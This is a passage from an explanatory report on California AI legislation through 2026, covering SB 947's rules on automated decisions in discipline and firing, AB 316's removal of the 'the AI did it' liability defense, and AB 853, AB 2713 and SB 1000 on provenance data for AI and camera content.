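| List of systems | All ADS in use | None |
| Workers' legal rights | No identifying, profiling, predicting or punishing workers for using them | No predicting and then punishing |
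| Customer ratings | Not the only or primary input | No limit |
| Human review, if the employer relies primarily on an ADS | Review the output and gather other relevant information | Corroborate the decision; drop the output if that fails |
| Notice after the decision | Use of an ADS, a contact, data rights | Similar, plus a statement that a human corroborated the output |
| Access to data | A copy of the past 12 months | A "meaningful, objective description" |
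| Burden of proof | No special rule | Largely on the employer |
| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |

SB 947 fully addresses Newsom's first objection. It does not require employers to notify anyone about scheduling tools or to keep a list. They must notify only workers whom they discipline or fire primarily on the basis of an ADS. The bill also removes the limit on customer ratings, Newsom's only example of an overly broad restriction.

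The changes to the text explain why Newsom could drop his first two arguments, but not his third, that the privacy agency's rules should be assessed before a new law was enacted. He signed SB 947 three months before companies already using automated technology had to comply with the rules' main duties, so there was very little to assess by then. Something else must explain why he dropped the third argument, and union pressure is an obvious candidate.

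The removal of contractors is harder to trace to the veto. Newsom had not objected to covering them, and had cited help for independent contractors as an advantage of the privacy rules. App-based drivers in California, including delivery drivers, generally work as independent contractors under Proposition 22, which voters passed in 2020, so SB 947 does not cover most of them.

A driver employed by a delivery company does get some protection. The company could base its score entirely on customer ratings, but if it relied primarily on the score to fire the driver, a person would have to corroborate the decision. This check could be weak because the law allows the person to use the same data that went into the score. The new law is tougher than SB 7 in another respect. If the reviewer finds the score inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or the company cannot corroborate it, the law bars the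 company from using it in the decision.

The burden of proof is also an improvement for workers. Once someone shows that the employer used an ADS, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. A manager who claims to have only glanced at the score would need evidence. But the clause applies after proof that an ADS was used for "a disciplinary or deactivation decision," and does not mention termination at that point, so an employer could try to argue that firings fall outside it. "Deactivation" was probably left over from the version that covered contractors.

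### What labor and business said about the new law

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) declared victory and called the laws Newsom signed that day the strongest AI guardrails in the country, but its president, Lorena Gonzalez, told CalMatters that SB 947 "should be a stronger bill." McNerney had said when the bill passed that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans," according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

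Annette Bernhardt, who studies workplace technology at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, called the new laws a breakthrough in an interview for *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026). She said there had been "literally no rules of the road" for electronic monitoring and algorithmic management. That is an overstatement, since the Civil Rights Council's rules had been in force for a year. However, those rules address discrimination and do not generally require a human to check a firing.

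Employers still opposed SB 947 after the cuts. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). In *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills*, the California Farm Bureau complained that the bill regulated "low-risk applications" and exposed employers to legal risk. This is similar to Newsom's complaint about innocuous tools, but it fits SB 947 much less well, because the new law requires review and notice only when someone may lose a job or face discipline. The League of California Cities, whose members are also covered as employers, was among the opponents in April.

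On the same day, Newsom signed SB 951, AB 1883, AB 1331 and AB 1979. SB 951 requires certain layoff notices to disclose when AI is a substantial cause. AB 1883 restricts surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems, and AB 1331 generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms. AB 1979 keeps decisions about patient care with licensed professionals. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had pushed for. The two he vetoed would have protected health care workers.

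## Liability and provenance: AB 316 and AB 853

Newsom signed AB 316 and AB 853 in October 2025. AB 316 concerns lawsuits over harm caused by AI, and AB 853 concerns the provenance data attached to images, video and audio. Neither law limits what an AI system may do.

### The defense that AB 316 removes

AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI caused the harm on its own. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) adds this rule to the Civil Code as section 1714.46. It covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, with no exemption for small businesses. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the rule applies in any civil action and to tools ranging from search engines to frontier models.

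Defendants can still present evidence about causation (whether the AI's output led to the injury) and foreseeability (whether a careful company would have expected such harm). They can also argue comparative fault, meaning that someone else is partly to blame, and raise any other affirmative defense, such as that the plaintiff sued too late.

### One lawsuit against two companies

Suppose a pharmacy chain answers customers' questions with an AI assistant licensed from a developer. A customer asks whether two medicines are safe to take together, the assistant wrongly answers yes, and the customer is hospitalized. The customer sues both companies for negligence and must prove that each one had a duty to take care, failed to do so and thereby caused the injury.

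Under AB 316, the pharmacy cannot argue that it owes nothing because the assistant came up with the answer by itself. The developer cannot argue this either, even if none of its engineers can explain the answer. But the companies could still argue that:

- the customer had taken both pills before asking, so the answer did not cause the injury
- the developer had tested the assistant on thousands of drug combinations and had no reason to expect this mistake
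- the other company was at fault, because the pharmacy had switched off a safety check or the developer had hidden known errors
- the customer had ignored a printed warning on the bottle

A jury might put 60 percent of the fault on the pharmacy, 30 percent on the developer and 10 percent on the customer. As the statute is worded, the companies could not ask the jury to put any of the fault on the AI assistant, which has no money to pay damages.

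AB 316 does not impose strict liability, under which a plaintiff can win without proving that the defendant was at fault. If both companies had taken reasonable care, the customer would lose the negligence claim. Strict liability already applies to certain products, and AB 316 neither extends nor narrows it. Unlike SB 243, AB 316 does not create a new right to sue.

### Did AB 316 change the law?

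The bill's sponsors, the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety, presented it as a way to keep existing law working. In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the Organization for Social Media Safety argued that California could not wait decades for courts to decide whether social media companies could blame autonomous AI. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) supported the bill as "a small step" and stressed that it would not make a plaintiff's case easier to prove.

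The defense was rare, and the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with it. Its example of an attempt was a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after booking at full price. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

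The technology industry groups Chamber of Progress and TechNet called AB 316 premature and argued that it would stifle innovation. TechNet added that the bill risked imposing strict liability and inviting frivolous lawsuits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered that the bill did not change the basis for liability and only removed a "theoretical defense" that would probably have failed anyway. That is a good answer to TechNet, but the bill seems less necessary if the defense would probably have failed without it.

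TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later made a better objection. They feared judges might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Both committees' summaries of the bill at that stage list only the ban on the defense. The final text adds a clause protecting evidence on those three subjects, so legislators seem to have accepted the point.

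The clause also made the law weaker than the Assembly Judiciary Committee had expected. The committee thought the bill would bar defendants from arguing that an AI acted unforeseeably, but they can now make that argument. The developer in the pharmacy case cannot tell the jury that the assistant acted alone, but it can use much of the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen the answer. Judges will have to decide how to tell the two arguments apart. The developer might still lose, because a company that knows its models are unpredictable can't easily claim that a wrong answer was unforeseeable.

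AB 316 has no clause on lawsuits that were already under way when it took effect in January 2026, such as the Raine family's case against OpenAI. Courts may have to decide whether it applies to them.

### Following a photograph

AB 853 amends the California AI Transparency Act, which the legislature passed in 2024 as SB 942. The original act covered only companies whose generative AI systems had more than a million monthly users. It required them to put a latent disclosure, a mark that software can read but people don't notice, in the images, video and audio their systems made, but not in text. They also had to offer a free tool for detecting the mark.

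The California Legislature's *AB-853 California AI Transparency Act* (2025) delayed these duties from January 1 to August 2, 2026, and added duties for platforms, websites that host AI models, and makers of cameras and phones. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713 (Wicks)* (2026) describes the whole scheme as a three-step plan: label AI content "fake," label much real content "real," and display the labels online.

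The table includes changes that Newsom signed in September 2026.

| Stage | Responsible party | Duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or phone | Manufacturer | Embed its name, the device's name and version, and the time and date by default | January 1, 2028, for devices first produced for sale in California from then on |
| AI editing tool | Company that makes the AI system | Embed its name, the system's name and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether AI created or altered the file | August 2, 2026; revised September 30, 2026 |
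| Website offering AI models for download | The website | Not knowingly offer a system that omits the required disclosures | January 1, 2027 |
| Social network, search engine or similar platform | The platform, if it has more than 2 million monthly users | Detect, display and not knowingly strip provenance data | January 1, 2027 |

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a protest with a phone model that first went on sale in 2028. The phone records which device took the picture and when, but the law doesn't require it to record the photographer's name or location. The photographer then uses an AI tool to add smoke, and the tool must embed its own record. If the photographer had only cropped the picture or changed its colors, the tool would not have had to add one.

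When the photographer posts the picture, the social network has to look for provenance data and tell viewers whether it identifies the picture as coming from a camera or an AI system. Viewers must be able to inspect that data. They can also submit the picture to the AI company's free verification tool, but the tool only has to recognize that company's own output, so someone who doesn't know which AI made a picture might have to try several companies' tools.

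Only government lawyers, such as the attorney general or a city attorney, can seek the civil penalty. The 2024 act set it at $5,000 per violation, and AB 853 extended the penalty to the businesses it brought under the act. For AI companies, platforms and device makers, each day counts as a separate violation, so a 30-day lapse could cost $150,000.

### Where the chain breaks

Many genuine photographs will carry no provenance data for years, because the camera rule does not apply to models already on sale before 2028 and people keep phones and cameras for a long time. Platforms will have to display provenance data starting in 2027, a year before any manufacturer has to supply it. An unlabeled picture could therefore be a real photograph from an older phone or a fake from a system that ignored the law.

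People can also remove provenance data. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reports that screenshots, file compression and programs such as Photoshop can strip watermarks (marks embedded in the content itself) fairly easily. AB 853 bars large platforms from knowingly stripping provenance data, but it does not require ordinary editing software to preserve it. An earlier version of the bill would have banned tools designed mainly to remove latent disclosures, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 853 (Wicks)* (2025), but the final text does not include that ban.

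Labels can also be false. Someone can feed a real photograph into an AI system and get it back unchanged except for a watermark that identifies it as AI output. A politician caught on camera could then point to the watermark as proof that the picture is fake. Better preservation of labels would not help, because the platform would still display the misleading one.

The 2024 act did not require AI companies to use a common standard for their disclosures, while AB 853 required platforms to read data only if it followed widely adopted standards. An AI company and a platform could therefore both obey the law without the viewer seeing a label. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the 2024 act, described this gap in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), an analysis of his bill to fix it.

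### Newsom's request and the 2026 laws

Newsom signed AB 853, but in his signing message he raised concerns about technical feasibility and asked the legislature for a follow-up bill in 2026.

The industry had made a similar complaint before the bill passed. The Consumer Technology Association told the California Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 that AB 853 "attempts to legislate before the tools for compliance are widely available." TechNet and CCIA also opposed the bill. Consumer Reports supported it because the 2024 act covered only AI content, while AB 853 would mark real recordings and show people the results. It expected the law to speed up adoption of voluntary standards that technology companies were already developing. CITED, which sponsored AB 853, argued that people were increasingly unable to tell AI content from real content and that trust in information would keep eroding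 without such tools.

The Consumer Technology Association's argument was stronger for cameras than for AI systems. OpenAI had announced in March 2025 that images from its GPT-4o model would carry provenance data in an industry format. The committee acknowledged that the technology for some kinds of recording was still developing, and the bill's author, Buffy Wicks, agreed to postpone the device rules by two years. The final law also requires device makers to comply only where it is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards. These concessions address much of the objection, but a manufacturer that doesn't want to comply could dispute whether those conditions are met.

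Newsom got two follow-up laws, AB 2713 and SB 1000, which he signed on September 30, 2026. AB 2713, by Wicks, began with a different concern, that AB 853 would encourage piracy. Copyright owners had privately told Wicks this because AB 853 let platforms meet their duty to show provenance data by allowing users to download the content with its data attached. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), platforms can instead offer a download of the provenance data alone, in a format that users can't easily attach to something else. Platforms also must not knowingly strip data from files that users download, and they don't have to display personal information.

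The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists a ban on the "deletion of a digital watermark" among that day's new protections. The ban in AB 2713 is much narrower than that phrase suggests, because it applies only to large platforms that act knowingly and could feasibly have kept the data.

SB 1000 made bigger changes and took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), it removed the million-user threshold, so the act now covers every generative AI system publicly available in California, with a few exemptions. The mark must follow or work with widely recognized industry standards, which closes the gap Becker had described. AI companies may send users to another company's verification tool instead of building their own, which should help the smaller developers the act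 now covers.

The law also has new rules for companies that license an AI system and then modify it. An AI company that knows a licensee has disabled the disclosures has 72 hours to end the license or notify the licensee. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. TechNet had complained that an earlier version made developers police their customers. SB 1000 does not require developers to monitor licensees. But they must report a licensee to the attorney general if it fails to respond to a notice or reports that it has neither fixed the system nor stopped using it.

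The 2024 act overlooked people with ALS or cerebral palsy who speak through AI voice tools. Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, pointed out that a label could present their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability. Until January 1, 2029, SB 1000 exempts systems designed primarily as assistive technology. A company that falsely claims the exemption faces a $50,000 penalty.

The most disputed change was that AI companies no longer have to let users add a visible label. CITED objected that visible labels are the easiest way for consumers to tell where content came from, while TechNet called the labeling requirement "unfeasible." Becker worried that people would take unlabeled content to be authentic. CITED has a point about pictures that spread by email or on small websites, where no platform has to display the hidden data. But the label was optional, and anyone trying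 to deceive people would not have added it, so its loss matters mostly for honest users.

As of December 2026, only the duties of AI companies are in force. Platforms and model-hosting websites have until January 1, 2027, and device makers have until January 1, 2028. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out that, according to SB 1000's own findings, "AI provenance technology is still developing." AB 2713 changed only the rules for platforms, and SB 1000 was mainly about AI companies. Neither dealt directly with cameras, where the doubts about feasibility had been most specific.

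### Why Newsom vetoed SB 11

SB 11, by Senator Angelique Ashby, took a different approach to fake images and voices. It would have given anyone offering a tool for making digital replicas, which are realistic AI copies of real people, until December 1, 2026 to start warning users that unlawful use could make them liable. According to the California Legislature's *SB 11 (Ashby)*, the bill would also have clarified that the laws on false impersonation and on the use of a person's likeness cover digital replicas, and directed the state's Judicial Council to address AI-generated evidence in court.

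In his veto message, Newsom doubted that a warning would deter people who wanted to impersonate someone. That is convincing for a professional fraudster, who already knows that fraud is illegal, but less so for a teenager who makes a fake nude image of a classmate and may not realize how serious the consequences could be. AB 853 has a similar weakness, since a determined impersonator can remove the provenance data by taking a screenshot. But when the person who made the fake leaves the data in, it can still help viewers, who would never see a warning shown only to that person.

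As with the other two vetoed bills, much of SB 11 returned a year later without the part Newsom had criticized. On September 30, 2026, he signed SB 1111, which extends the laws on likeness and false impersonation to digital replicas. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1111* lists three provisions, none of which requires a warning or deals with evidence in court. One removes a presumption that had favored the employer, which makes it easier to sue over an advertisement that includes an employee's likeness.

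### Federal pressure on state AI laws

The Transparency Act took effect on August 2, 2026, and California expanded it eight weeks later, despite federal opposition to state AI regulation. In the last days of September, as Newsom was considering that year's bills, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington and endorsed a federal approach that favors self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Their endorsement did not override AB 316 or AB 853, which would take a federal law or a court ruling. AB 316 would be hard to weaken by pressuring state officials, because no regulator enforces it and private plaintiffs can invoke it in their own lawsuits.
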